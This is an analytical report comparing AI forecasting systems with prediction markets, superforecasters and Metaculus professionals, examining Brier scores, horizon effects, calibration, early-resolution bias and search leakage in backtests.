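Prophet Arena, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues built on the US prediction market Kalshi, records the market price at the time of each forecast. It adds 20 Kalshi events a day. An event such as the NBA championship contains a separate yes-or-no question for each team. Every model gets the same current prices and the same ten or so news items, which a search agent collects. The paper's results cover 1,367 events that ended before 11 October 2025, with an average of 53 questions each. Each event has equal weight, regardless of its number of questions.

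GPT-5 had the best Brier score of the 23 model versions, 0.184, and the market price scored 0.187. GPT-5's skill is 26% against a constant 50% forecast but only 1.6% against the price. Each score has a margin of error of 0.006, and the paper reports no paired difference, so GPT-5 and the price are tied. GPT-5 with a lower reasoning setting scored 0.187, and the other 21 versions did worse than the price. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.303, worse than a constant 50% forecast.

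Sports made up 76% of the events, which is one reason the scores are so close. Leagues try to keep their matches unpredictable, for example by capping teams' salary spending. The Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* compares two simple models of sports results. One uses only which team is at home, and the other also uses each team's win-loss record. The second beat the first by 0.8 percentage points, and the prediction market beat the second by only another 0.4.

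To check that the ranking of models holds up, Yang and colleagues also scored forecasts made up to 10 September 2025 on subsets with fewer sports events. These subsets also show where GPT-5's lead over the market comes from.

| Share of sports | Events | GPT-5 | Market price | GPT-5's skill against the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 816 | 0.179 | 0.188 | 5% |
| 50% | 250 | 0.146 | 0.164 | 11% |
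| 25% | 152 | 0.128 | 0.149 | 14% |

If about three quarters of the original mix was sports, these scores imply that GPT-5 and the market performed almost equally on sports, and that GPT-5 was ahead by roughly 0.03 on everything else. The scores in the last row have margins of error of 0.013 to 0.015, so the size of that lead is uncertain. The lead may also be unstable, since GPT-5's skill on the original mix was 5% in September and 1.6% for the full set a month later.

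#### Profit is a different test

Yang and colleagues also simulated betting one dollar on each question, on whichever side was underpriced according to the model's forecast. GPT-5's bets returned 94 cents per dollar on average, so they lost money despite its slightly better Brier score.

A forecaster can also make money with a worse Brier score than the market price. In an example adapted from the paper, an event has a 60% chance and a "yes" contract costs 50 cents. A forecaster who says 90% has an expected Brier score of 0.33, worse than the price's 0.25, but buys "yes" and gains 10 cents per contract on average. A forecaster who says 45% has a better score than the first, 0.26, but buys "no" and loses 10 cents per contract on average. Profit depends on whether the forecast is on the same side of the price as the true probability, and a trader can also skip questions. The forecasting company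 FutureSearch claims to be beating the stock market, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. That could be true even if its system had a mediocre Brier score.

### Why models led early and trailed late

The tie between GPT-5 and the market is an average of opposite results at long and short horizons. Yang and colleagues plotted Brier scores against the time left before an event ended. The models and the market all became more accurate as the end approached. Several leading models beat the market when the end was far away, but the market improved faster and overtook them in the final hours. The paper shows the scores only in a graph, so the size of the early lead is hard to judge. Unlike these models' lead over the market, AI weather models' lead over the physics-based model shrank at longer horizons.

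The forecasting schedule complicates the comparison because it concentrates forecasts near the end of each event. Each new forecast comes halfway between the previous one and the end, down to a minimum gap. An event that enters the benchmark 16 days ahead gets forecasts at 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 days and then at 12, 6 and 3 hours. Only two of those eight forecasts are a week or more ahead. With daily forecasts, it would be ten out of 16, and a pooled score would give more weight to the range where the models lead.

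The mix of events also changes with the horizon. If the market for a baseball game opens two days before the game, it can't contribute to the scores for a week ahead. The distant forecasts may contain fewer single games and more politics or economics, where GPT-5 did better against the market. This could create an early lead even if no model's skill depended on the horizon, but it wouldn't explain why the market does better just before the events resolve.

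#### Prior knowledge

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models do well early because they can draw on broad knowledge when there is little news. Their experiments give this explanation only limited support. On a sample of 100 events, they gave the models prices and news, prices alone, news alone, or neither. On average, the models did best with both and worst with neither. They did almost as well with prices alone as with both, so most of their accuracy came from the price.

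But that experiment pooled all distances. If prior knowledge explains the early lead, models that aren't given the price should still beat it when the end is far off. Repeating the no-price condition at each distance could test this.

#### Thin early trading

Early market prices may also be weak forecasts because few people are trading. Such prices can be out of date, and the way a benchmark converts them to probabilities can add error. Suppose the cheapest "yes" contract costs 30 cents and the cheapest "no" contract costs 98 cents. Dividing the "yes" price by the sum of the two prices gives a probability of 23%. But someone selling "no" at 98 cents is in effect offering to buy "yes" at 2 cents, so the midpoint between the buying and selling prices for "yes" gives 16%. In a busy market, the two contract prices add up to little more than a dollar, and the two methods give nearly the same probability.

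The calibration results fit this explanation. The average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency was 6.9 percentage points for the market and 4.2 for GPT-5. Correcting those gaps afterwards would improve a Brier score by at least the square of the average gap, which is about 0.005 for the market and 0.002 for GPT-5. The difference of 0.003 is as large as GPT-5's whole lead. This calculation is rough, because the two measures may weight events differently, but it suggests that a fixed correction to the prices might have done as well as GPT-5.

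#### Slow news and cautious probabilities

Shortly before a question resolves, traders can react to news within minutes, while the models depend on the search agent. For a question about the price of bitcoin on 4 July 2025, a trader could have looked at the live price. The agent's results, which the paper prints, included one item that had bitcoin trading at about $107,000 two days before that date and another that described it as struggling to get above $70,000.

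Slow news isn't a complete explanation, because the models are also given the market price and could match the market by repeating that price. They do worse only if they move away from it in the wrong direction. Yang and colleagues found that on questions that resolved "yes", most models gave lower probabilities than the market, and that they were especially unlikely to give probabilities close to 100%.

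This caution could explain why the models beat the market early and lose to it late. Suppose a program has no information about the events and just moves every market price a fifth of the way towards 50%. Early on, an event has a true chance of 60%, but the noisy price is equally likely to be 40% or 80%. The price has an expected Brier score of 0.280, and the program does better, with 0.266. Near the end, the true chance and the price are both 97%. The price then has an expected score of 0.029, and the program does worse, with 0.038.

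The models' late deficit is therefore easy to explain. Their early lead is harder to interpret because prior knowledge, noisy prices and the changing mix of events could each produce it. Only prior knowledge would show that the models forecast something that traders don't.

#### Forecasts in the last three hours

Yang and colleagues left forecasts from the last three hours out of their main results. Some sports markets stay open during the match, so traders can see the score while the models have only the search agent's news items. Every model gets the same items, so forecasts at that range are weak evidence of which model reasons better.

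That is a good reason to drop those forecasts when ranking models, but dropping them also removes the period in which the market does best. If the benchmark counted them, the market would probably be ahead of GPT-5.

### When the model can see the price

A model that sees the market price can get a good Brier score without doing any forecasting. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts on ForecastBench's main leaderboard had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. The model repeated the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference between its forecast and the price was half a percentage point.

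The market prices in the instructions were typically ten days old when the forecasts were due, so copying them was less accurate than using current prices would have been. Dominus found that, on 3,175 resolved questions, the old prices had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the prices on the due date had a score of 0.0767. Because the questions are the same, the difference shows the effect of distance alone. Being ten days further from the outcome made the market's score about 10% worse.

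#### The copier line

Dominus used these figures to calculate a "copier line", the score a forecaster would get by resubmitting the price from the instructions. On ForecastBench's adjusted scale, the due-date price scored 0.0769 in August 2026. Copying the older price from the instructions is 0.0076 worse, for a score of 0.0845, or 70.93 on the Brier Index.

| Forecaster | Brier Index | Adjusted Brier score |
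|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 | 0.250 |
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Copy of the price in the instructions | 70.93 | 0.085 |
| Copy of the due-date price | 72.26 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi | 76.6 | 0.055 |

ForecastBench's own models score much better than a constant 50% forecast when they are given the market price, but they would have scored higher still by repeating that price unchanged. Without the price, they barely beat 50%. These models run without search or other tools, so the comparison doesn't apply to systems like Cassi.

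The age of the baseline price also affects how many entries beat it. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did not beat the ten-day-old price, and 239 did not beat the price on the due date. The difference is 35 entries that beat the older price but not the newer one.

#### How many entries beat the market

Dominus also tested each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions by resampling its questions 2,000 times. After correction for multiple tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

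Dominus says 442 entries lost to the price they were shown, but the number is probably lower. The test uses ForecastBench's adjusted scores, which compare each forecast with the due-date price instead. An entry that exactly copied the price in its instructions would be 0.0076 behind the due-date price on average, and with enough questions it would count as significantly worse than the market.

The finding that no entry beat the market also calls for caution. To allow for lucky results among so many entries, Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last rank k where the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/527. Every entry up to that rank counts as a discovery, and on average at most 5% of discoveries should be false. The smallest p-values for beating the market were 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters, well above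 the thresholds of about 0.0001 and 0.0002 for the first two ranks.

No entry could have passed this test on its own, however good it was, because the smallest possible p-value with 2,000 resamples is 0.0005, and at least six entries had to reach that minimum for any to pass. The corrected result is therefore weak evidence that no entry beats the market.

Cassi and the superforecasters pass without the correction. Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 better than the market's (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040). The superforecasters' score was 0.017 better (0.002 to 0.035), a skill of 17% against the due-date price on their own questions. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is convincing for the superforecasters, whom researchers recruited before they had made the forecasts, but less so for Cassi. The Forecasting Research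 Institute singled out Cassi in July because it had overtaken the superforecasters on the same leaderboard, so it may have been selected partly because it was lucky.

Many of the questions also left little room for skill, because about half had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. Entries did best relative to the market when the price was close to 50%. Their performance relative to the market differed by 0.035 between the most and least certain questions, twice the superforecasters' lead. A test of what AI adds to the market would be more sensitive if it used mostly uncertain questions, chosen by their price on the forecast date.

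### Mixing a model with an outside forecast

A model that scores worse than the market can still improve the market's forecasts when the two are combined. Suppose a market gives 60% to every question, but half the events have a true chance of 70% and the other half 50%. A model separates the two kinds but exaggerates the difference, giving 90% to the first and 30% to the second. The market's expected Brier score is 0.24, and the model's is worse at 0.27. A weighted average of two thirds market and one third model gives exactly 70% and 50%, which lowers the expected score to 0.23.

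Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, work out when this happens. Let g be the outside forecast, f the model's forecast and y the outcome. The mixed forecast is g + λ(f − g), and the weight with the lowest expected Brier score is

λ = −E[(f − g)(g − y)] ÷ E[(f − g)²]

At that weight, the Brier score improves by

E[(f − g)(g − y)]² ÷ E[(f − g)²]

The model helps if its forecast tends to be higher than the outside forecast when the outside forecast is too low, and lower when the outside forecast is too high. The model's Brier score doesn't appear in either formula. In the example, the average of (f − g)(g − y) is −0.03 and the average of (f − g)² is 0.09, so λ is one third and the improvement is 0.01.

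The test used 4,974 resolved questions and four open models, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and two Llama models. The outside forecasts came from markets, forecasting crowds and statistical models. The best single model scored 0.0946 (lower is better), 25% worse than the outside forecasts' 0.0757 after a correction for calibration. The mix scored 0.0732, 3.4% better than the outside forecasts (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%). The method learned the weights for each source only from questions that had already resolved.

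| Source of the outside forecast | Questions | Outside forecast | Mix | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0597 | 0.6% |
| Manifold | 1,037 | 0.0731 | 0.0694 | 5% |
| INFER (forecasting crowd) | 601 | 0.0716 | 0.0668 | 7% |
| Crowd questions from ForecastBench | 912 | 0.0582 | 0.0552 | 5% |
| Statistical models, FRED economic data | 214 | 0.1678 | 0.1600 | 5% |
| Statistical models, Yahoo Finance | 95 | 0.2418 | 0.2415 | 0.1% |

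The models added almost nothing to Polymarket, where people trade real money, and the interval for that gain includes zero. They added more to Manifold, where most trading has used play money. Within the markets and crowds, the models' combined weight was 20% for the quarter of questions with the fewest participants and 3% for the quarter with the most. This supports the idea that thin trading explains part of the models' early lead in Prophet Arena, though busy and quiet markets may differ in other ways.

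On the 520 questions based on data series, the outside forecast was usually an average of four or five simple statistical methods, including persistence and ARIMA. It scored 0.174, slightly better than the specialised AI time-series models Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai, which scored about 0.176. Mixing it with the language models' forecasts improved the score to 0.169.

#### Showing the model the outside forecast

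In the main experiment, Tiwari and colleagues didn't show the language models the outside forecasts. When they did, the models' own Brier score improved from 0.102 to 0.098, but the largest possible gain from mixing the models' forecasts with the outside ones fell from 0.0015 to 0.0007. The models' forecasts had moved closer to the outside ones and contained less new information. An evaluator who includes the price in the instructions and ranks models by their Brier score may therefore prefer a version that is less useful to someone who already has the price.

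The evidence for the 3.4% improvement has limits. The models made their forecasts after the questions had resolved, although their training data ended at least a month before each forecast date. On a separate set of 1,173 questions from late February 2026 onwards, the gain was 0.0023, with an interval from −0.0004 to 0.0049, which is consistent with no gain. The models were also small by current standards and had no search tool. A stronger system might find more that the market has missed, or mostly news that traders have already used. Tiwari and colleagues don't report the gain at each horizon, so it is unclear whether mixing helps more at longer horizons.

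### The Financial Times test on interest rates

The US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions are among the hardest events to forecast better than a market price, because large financial markets follow them closely. *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) describes a study in which Kalshi had a "perfect forecast record" on these decisions. If the outcome with the highest market price always happens, another forecaster can't be right more often than the market, and can only get a better Brier score by being more confident in the same outcome.

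In the Financial Times backtest, the AI system only matched the market. Its written reasoning, which Good Judgment quotes, suggests that this was because it relied on market prices. For the April 2026 meeting, it "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, its listed starting points were Polymarket and FedWatch, a tool that converts futures prices into probabilities. A system that stays close to the market price will match the market regardless of its skill in analyzing monetary policy.

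Good Judgment's *Featured > Alternative data* reports the newspaper's finding that superforecasters were 30% more accurate on average than futures prices in 2024–2025. Its *Featured > Monetary Policy Radar* quotes the newspaper as finding that they were also ahead in 2023. The superforecasters were certain of the September 2025 rate cut. Before the cut, the AI system's probability dropped below 90% and then moved back towards the market, which resembles the cautious forecasts of the models in Prophet Arena.

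A clearer example of independent judgement comes from March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Futures prices shifted towards no further rate rises, but the superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and rates kept rising. Good Judgment argues that an AI system tied to market trackers couldn't have done the same. That is plausible for this system, but the backtest starts in November 2024 and doesn't include a comparable shock.

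Forecasts made six months before a meeting would give both people and AI more room to beat the price, because the decision is much less certain then. But there are few meetings to test, and six-month forecasts for neighbouring meetings would be based on much the same economic news.

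## AI and professional forecasters in Metaculus tournaments

The Forecasting Research Institute found that AI has likely reached parity on ForecastBench, but that finding relies on human forecasts from 2024. Metaculus gives people and AI systems the same questions in the same week, so it can compare them directly. Its tournaments come close to the contest Good Judgment has asked for, but their questions cover events only a few months ahead.

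### How the tournaments work

In the third quarter of 2024, Metaculus held its first tournament for bots, which are programs that use language models to research and forecast. It now runs three seasons a year under the name FutureEval. The bots forecast before anyone knows the outcomes. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's review of eleven analyses, explains that this is because Metaculus distrusts claims of human-level accuracy that rest on backtests.

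*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 season, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. The questions opened between January and mid-April and resolved by the end of May. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their record on the site and their clear explanations, answered 99 of the same questions. Of these, 63 were yes-or-no questions answered with a probability, 27 were numeric questions answered with a distribution, and nine were multiple choice. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and what petrol would cost in the United States in April.

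The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots had only the last 90 minutes of those three days. Neither side could see the other's forecasts, and Metaculus scored the forecast each had in place when the question closed. The two sides therefore had the same horizon and access to nearly the same news.

Wilson compares teams rather than individuals. Each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities or, for numeric questions, the average of their distributions. The bot team consists of the ten bots with the highest total scores on questions that the professionals didn't answer. Choosing them by their results on the shared questions would have favoured bots that were lucky on them.

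### Peer scores and baseline scores

Metaculus bases its scores on ln p, where p is the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. This is the logarithmic score without the minus sign, so higher is better. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes two ways to make the number easier to read. For yes-or-no questions, the baseline score is

baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

A forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. A forecast of 80% scores 68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't. On multiple-choice questions, a forecast scores 0 if it gives every option the same probability, and on numeric questions, a flat distribution scores 0.

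The peer score replaces this fixed reference with the other entrants:

peer score = 100 × (own ln p − average ln p of everyone else)

The peer scores on any question add up to zero. The head-to-head score applies the same idea to two teams. It equals 100 × ln(bot team's p ÷ professional team's p), so it is negative when the professionals did better.

A peer score adjusts for difficulty, because a surprising outcome lowers everyone's ln p. But it can't show whether anyone beat a simple rule. Suppose three entrants forecast events that happen 10% of the time. One always says 30%, another 40% and the third 50%. The first averages a peer score of +18, about the same as the winner of the spring bot tournament. Someone who always said 10% would beat that entrant by an average of 12 points per question.

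The baseline score compares forecasters with a very weak rule, the flat forecast, which Metaculus calls "pretty easy to beat". In the second quarter of 2025, 20% of the yes-or-no questions in the bot tournament resolved "yes", so always forecasting 20% would have earned an average baseline score of +28. In spring 2026, 33% resolved "yes", and always forecasting 33% would have earned about +9. A forecaster's baseline score could therefore have fallen by 19 points between the two seasons with no loss of skill.

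### The gap between bots and professionals

The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score in each season with a professional team. The summer 2026 result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Its interval is estimated from the published p-value, and the spring p-value is double the published one-sided figure.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | p-value |
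|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 0.49 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 0.935 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did. At −0.26, the difference is 0.3%.

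The only clear change between neighbouring seasons is the jump of almost 19 points from the second quarter of 2025 to spring 2026, which is about four times its standard error. The gain of one point by summer could easily be chance (p = 0.784). The summer tie has a smaller gap than the spring tie but is less precise, with an interval that includes leads of about six points for either team. With about 100 shared questions, that interval implies a standard deviation of roughly 32 points per question. Detecting a true lead of five points would then take about 320 questions, and a lead of one point about 8,000.

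One extreme question can also shift a season's average by several points. Metaculus lists the questions on which the bots and the professionals differed most. On one of them, the professionals gave a 0.7% chance that a Metaculus bot would reach the top 100 of a tournament in early 2025, and the bots gave 81%. The professionals had seen that the bots ranked 277th and 299th. The bots had not found their own rankings and their forecasts reflected optimism about AI, but they turned out to be right. Those two probabilities give a head-to-head score of +475, enough to raise a 100-question average by almost five points.

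#### Why the gap closed

Changes in the mix of questions explain little of the bots' improvement between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. Metaculus suggests that the professionals' lead grew in 2025 partly because the tournaments added numeric and multiple-choice questions, on which bots were weaker. But by spring 2026 the bots' score had improved on all three types of question, from −14.8 to −2.5 on yes-or-no questions, from −32.9 to −5.0 on multiple-choice questions and from −23.2 to +3.5 on numeric questions. With the earlier season's mix of questions, their spring score would still have been about −1.6.

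Better models and better programs around them are more likely explanations. *AI Forecasting in 2026* estimates that the best models gain about 0.9 points a month, or roughly eight over the nine months between the two seasons. It also finds that in autumn 2025 the five best bots with programs that run many searches and combine several forecasts beat a simple bot using the same model by 5 to 11 points. Together these gains would account for most of the 19 points, though some bots already had such programs in early 2025.

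The simple bots' rankings fit this explanation. Metaculus runs its own bots with a short fixed prompt and one search tool. The best of them came second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but 18th out of 173 in spring 2026.

Part of the earlier gap also came from poor calibration. Correcting the bots' probabilities with a fitted curve improved their Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions from the first half of 2025.

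#### What "level with professionals" means

In spring, the professional team scored higher than the bot team on 64% of the questions, which would rarely happen by chance if each side were equally likely to win. The teams' average scores were nearly equal because the bots won by larger margins. For example, if the professionals led by an average of 10 points on the questions they won, the bots must have led by about 14 on the rest. Someone who wanted the forecast that was usually closer would still have chosen the professionals.

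Individual professionals also remain ahead of most bots. In the second quarter of 2025, all ten professionals outscored every bot. In a combined ranking of individual bots and professionals, professionals took nine of the top ten places in spring 2026 and six in summer, including the top four. Adding bots to a team eventually stops helping. In summer, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

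### The Metaculus Cup

In the Metaculus Cup, bots and members of the public compete on one leaderboard. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the season that ended in September 2026, the first time an AI had won.

The Cup tests a slightly different ability from the matches against professionals. A forecaster's score on a question is the average over the whole time the question is open, and any time before the first forecast counts as zero. In an example from Metaculus, a question stays open for five days and resolves "yes". Someone who forecasts 40% on day two, 70% on day three and 80% on day five has daily baseline scores of 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, for an average of +27. The Cup averages peer scores in the same way. It therefore rewards forecasters who start early and keep updating, which bots can do without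 fatigue. The averaging also combines forecasts from every horizon into one score.

The ranking uses total scores, so it also depends on how many questions each entrant answers. In spring 2026, Metaculus's own bot based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130, in the top 3%, but it also ranked 33rd against only the 54 people who had forecast more than three quarters of the questions. More elaborate bots did better. An entry from Preseen, the AI company that de Neufville works with, came third that season.

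The summer result was close until late in the season. According to de Neufville, a bot called laertes led on 20 August with 661 points, followed by two people with 621 and 588 and Cassi's bot with 557. AI systems finished first and second, so at least one bot other than laertes must have passed both people in the last weeks.

Leads of this size are weak evidence of who forecasts better. The Cup has only about fifty questions a season, according to Astral Codex Ten. If the difference between two equally good entrants varied by 32 points per question, as in the summer team match, luck alone would typically separate their totals by about 230 points. Averaging over each question's lifetime may reduce the noise, but probably not enough to make a 40-point lead meaningful. The presence of several bots near the top is better evidence than the order in which they finished. On 20 August, AI systems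 held five of the top ten places.

### The missing horizons and simple rules

Wilson's analyses of the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 break down the results by question type, language model and team size. Neither splits the results by the time left until resolution, and neither scores a base-rate or persistence forecast.

The professionals' earlier lead and the recent tie are therefore averages over horizons from days to a few months. Bots might be ahead on questions that resolve in a week, where fast and thorough searching helps most, and behind on those that resolve in three months, or the reverse. Good Judgment objected in July 2026 that Metaculus's questions are all short-term and so limit what anyone can conclude. It also cited the professionals' large lead in every quarterly contest, but Metaculus didn't publish the spring result until September.

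The tie is also hard to interpret without a simple baseline. If a simple rule had scored within a point of both teams, skill would have made little difference on these questions, and a tie would be unsurprising. The tie would be strong evidence that bots can match professionals at something difficult if the rule had trailed both teams by 30 points.

Many of the questions would be easy to forecast with a rule. An evaluator could predict April's petrol price from the latest price and the size of past monthly changes, and Tesla's deliveries from the number it delivered in the same quarter a year earlier.

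Simple rules may already account for much of the bots' skill. In the standard prompt for its own bots, Metaculus asks for the time left and the outcome if nothing changes, and tells the model that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. In a survey after the autumn 2025 tournament, 40% of the top 15 prize-winners said their bots explicitly calculated base rates, compared with 7% of the lower half of winners. The survey had only 39 responses and tested many features, so this result is weak, but it suggests that base rates would be a fair and demanding baseline for the best bots.

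Bots and professionals can also follow different simple patterns. In August 2024, bots gave a 62% chance that China's youth unemployment rate would exceed 18%, and professionals gave 6%. The bots extrapolated July's sharp rise, while the professionals expected the usual seasonal fall. The rate did exceed 18%. Scoring a trend rule and a seasonal rule on many such questions would show whether either group was better at choosing between them.

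#### The model leaderboard

Metaculus also runs its simple bots on most of the open questions on its main site and keeps a continuous leaderboard of the underlying models. The leaderboard's fixed zero point is GPT-4o, an older model, rather than a simple rule. It counts only forecasts from a model's first year of forecasting, which limits the knowledge gap but doesn't separate short horizons from long ones.

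In spring 2026, the best model on this leaderboard was still about 16 points behind the professionals. Based on a straight-line projection, the leaderboard's simple bots would catch up around June 2027. This doesn't conflict with the tournament results, because the bots that tied with professionals there used much more elaborate programs.

*Metaculus predictions are much better than low information*, an outside analysis from 2023, compared the site's human forecasts on yes-or-no questions with a simple rule. Its author considered a rule that would move towards 0 or 1 as a deadline approached, which would have suited a comparison across horizons, but chose a simpler one. The same test for bots would need only their past forecasts and the questions' dates.

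### Forecasts about US politics

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, published *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which shows side by side the forecasts of experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies (Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch). Each probability applies to a stated horizon, and readers can filter the questions by horizon or by whether they have resolved.

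The set doesn't yet show who forecasts better. Bright Line Watch checked the status of the questions on 19 August and continued to display resolved and annulled ones, but it doesn't report how many have resolved or give accuracy scores. The experts answered only six of the questions, so even after all six resolve, one surprising outcome could determine whether they or the AI systems score better.

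The forecasts were also made on different dates. Mantic made its forecasts on 16 June, Preseen on 8 and 21 July, and FutureSearch between 7 and 27 July. The experts' deadline was 27 July, and the Metaculus figures are from 11 August. For a question that resolves on 3 November, Mantic's horizon is 140 days and the Metaculus community's is 84. The community had eight more weeks of news, so a better score wouldn't show that it was better at forecasting.

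An evaluator could correct much of this by using the community's forecast from the day each AI system answered, if the question was already open. Bright Line Watch publishes the experts' median forecast and a version adjusted for their pessimism, and scoring the two separately would show whether the adjustment works equally well at every horizon. The comparison would also need a base rate for each type of event and horizon.

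## Testing long horizons without waiting for outcomes

Resolution lag, the wait between collecting forecasts and being able to score them, is a bigger problem for AI than for people. The 25-year forecasts from 1997 were still informative when Tetlock and colleagues scored them in 2022, because proliferation specialists still exist and do much the same work. AI developers replace a model long before anyone can score its five-year forecasts. Newer systems have already overtaken Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best language model in ForecastBench's first results, but its five-year forecasts don't resolve until July 2029. By then, its scores may help explain how AI forecasting developed, but nobody will be deciding whether to rely on that model.

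An impatient evaluator might score whatever has resolved so far, but this can reverse the ranking of forecasters.

### Early-resolution bias

Suppose each of many events has a 5% chance of happening in any year, and for each one a question asks whether it will happen within five years. The correct forecast is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. A question can resolve "yes" at any time, but it can't resolve "no" until the five years are over. After one year, about 5% of the questions have resolved, all of them "yes". On these questions the correct forecast has a Brier score of 0.60, while a forecast of 90% scores 0.01. The 90% forecast keeps this lead until the end of the fifth year. Once all the questions resolve, the correct forecast scores 0.175 and the 90% forecast scores 0.63.

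Adding new questions every year reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If an evaluator starts a batch of the same size each year, after six years two batches are complete, and the only resolved questions in the other four are those answered "yes". The answer is "yes" for 37% of all resolved questions instead of 22.6%, so the scores still favour people who exaggerate risks.

The remedy is to score each question on a date fixed in advance. A question about the five years to December 2031 should enter the average in December 2031, even if the event happens in 2027. An evaluator who wants results sooner can ask about the same events with a one-year deadline. Those questions all resolve after a year, when the correct forecast of 5% scores 0.05 and a forecast of 90% scores 0.77. ForecastBench's data-series questions already have a fixed outcome date for each horizon.

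The same bias affects tests on past questions, where it can give away the answer. Paleka and colleagues use the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows the test is taking place in 2025 can deduce that the answer is "no", because "yes" could not have been confirmed yet. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in a way that made forecasting unnecessary. They recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

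### Backtests on frozen web pages

A backtest avoids the wait by asking about events that have already happened and hiding any information from after the question date. For a forecaster that searches the web, the safest method is to save the pages when the questions are written. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents using Bench to the Future 2, for which the forecasting company FutureSearch saved pages in this way.

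*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that produced the questions. In autumn 2025, AI agents read news articles and company forecasts and wrote 1,499 yes-or-no questions about events between 15 October and 31 December. Other agents looked up the answers in January 2026, after every deadline had passed, which avoids early-resolution bias. An expert checked 100 of the answers and found two that were wrong and two that should have been annulled. If 2% of the recorded answers are wrong, even a perfect forecaster would score 0.02 instead of 0.

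Liptay and colleagues kept 1,417 of the questions and saved about 10,000 web pages for each. An agent can search only these pages, so the team can repeat a test months later under the same conditions. The table shows results for the 1,367 questions that all the systems answered. The skill figures use the hindsight base rate as their baseline. Its Brier score is about 0.199, calculated by rearranging Murphy's decomposition of the published scores.

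| Forecaster | Brier score | Skill against the hindsight base rate |
|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's own system | 0.119 | 40% |
| Average of four agents | 0.125 | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.130 | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.141 | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.152 | 24% |

These are substantial leads over the base rate, but they were measured only at short range, with a longest horizon of about eleven weeks. Liptay and colleagues also pool all horizons in their accuracy tables, so the tables don't show whether the agents do better at two weeks than at ten.

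Saved pages can't extend the test much further for a new model. The model's training data must end before the question date, so the longest clean horizon is the time since its training cutoff. In December 2026, a model with a December 2025 cutoff can be cleanly backtested over one year at most. A five-year backtest would require a cutoff in December 2021 or earlier. GPT-3.5, with a September 2021 cutoff, would qualify, but it is far weaker than current models.

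A frozen set of pages also goes out of date. The questions in the original Bench to the Future (2025) predate most leading models' training cutoffs, and its successor is already starting to have the same problem. When Liptay and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data run to January 2026, the model appeared to use information from after October 2025.

### Leaks through search

Many backtests rely on a search engine's date filter instead of saved pages. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested these filters on almost 400 resolved questions. For 41% of the questions, Google's filter let through at least one page that directly revealed the answer, and DuckDuckGo's did so for 55%. Some pages had been updated without a change of date, and others had links to newer stories beside an old article. A language model that forecast from leak-free pages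 had a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than always forecasting 50%. Its score was 0.10 when it used pages that stated the answer or strongly hinted at it.

Leaks were most common for question dates in 2021 and 2022, where more than 46% of the retrieved pages contained later information. Older pages have had more time to be updated. This is a particular problem for measuring skill by horizon, because a five-year backtest has to start from an earlier date than a one-year backtest. Extra leakage at long horizons could make a falling skill curve look flat.

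Even after pages that mention later events are removed, a present-day search engine's ranking of old pages can hint at what happened. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a filter for pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which few people outside the field would have had a reason to look for at the time. A simple word-matching search would avoid this hint but find less useful material.

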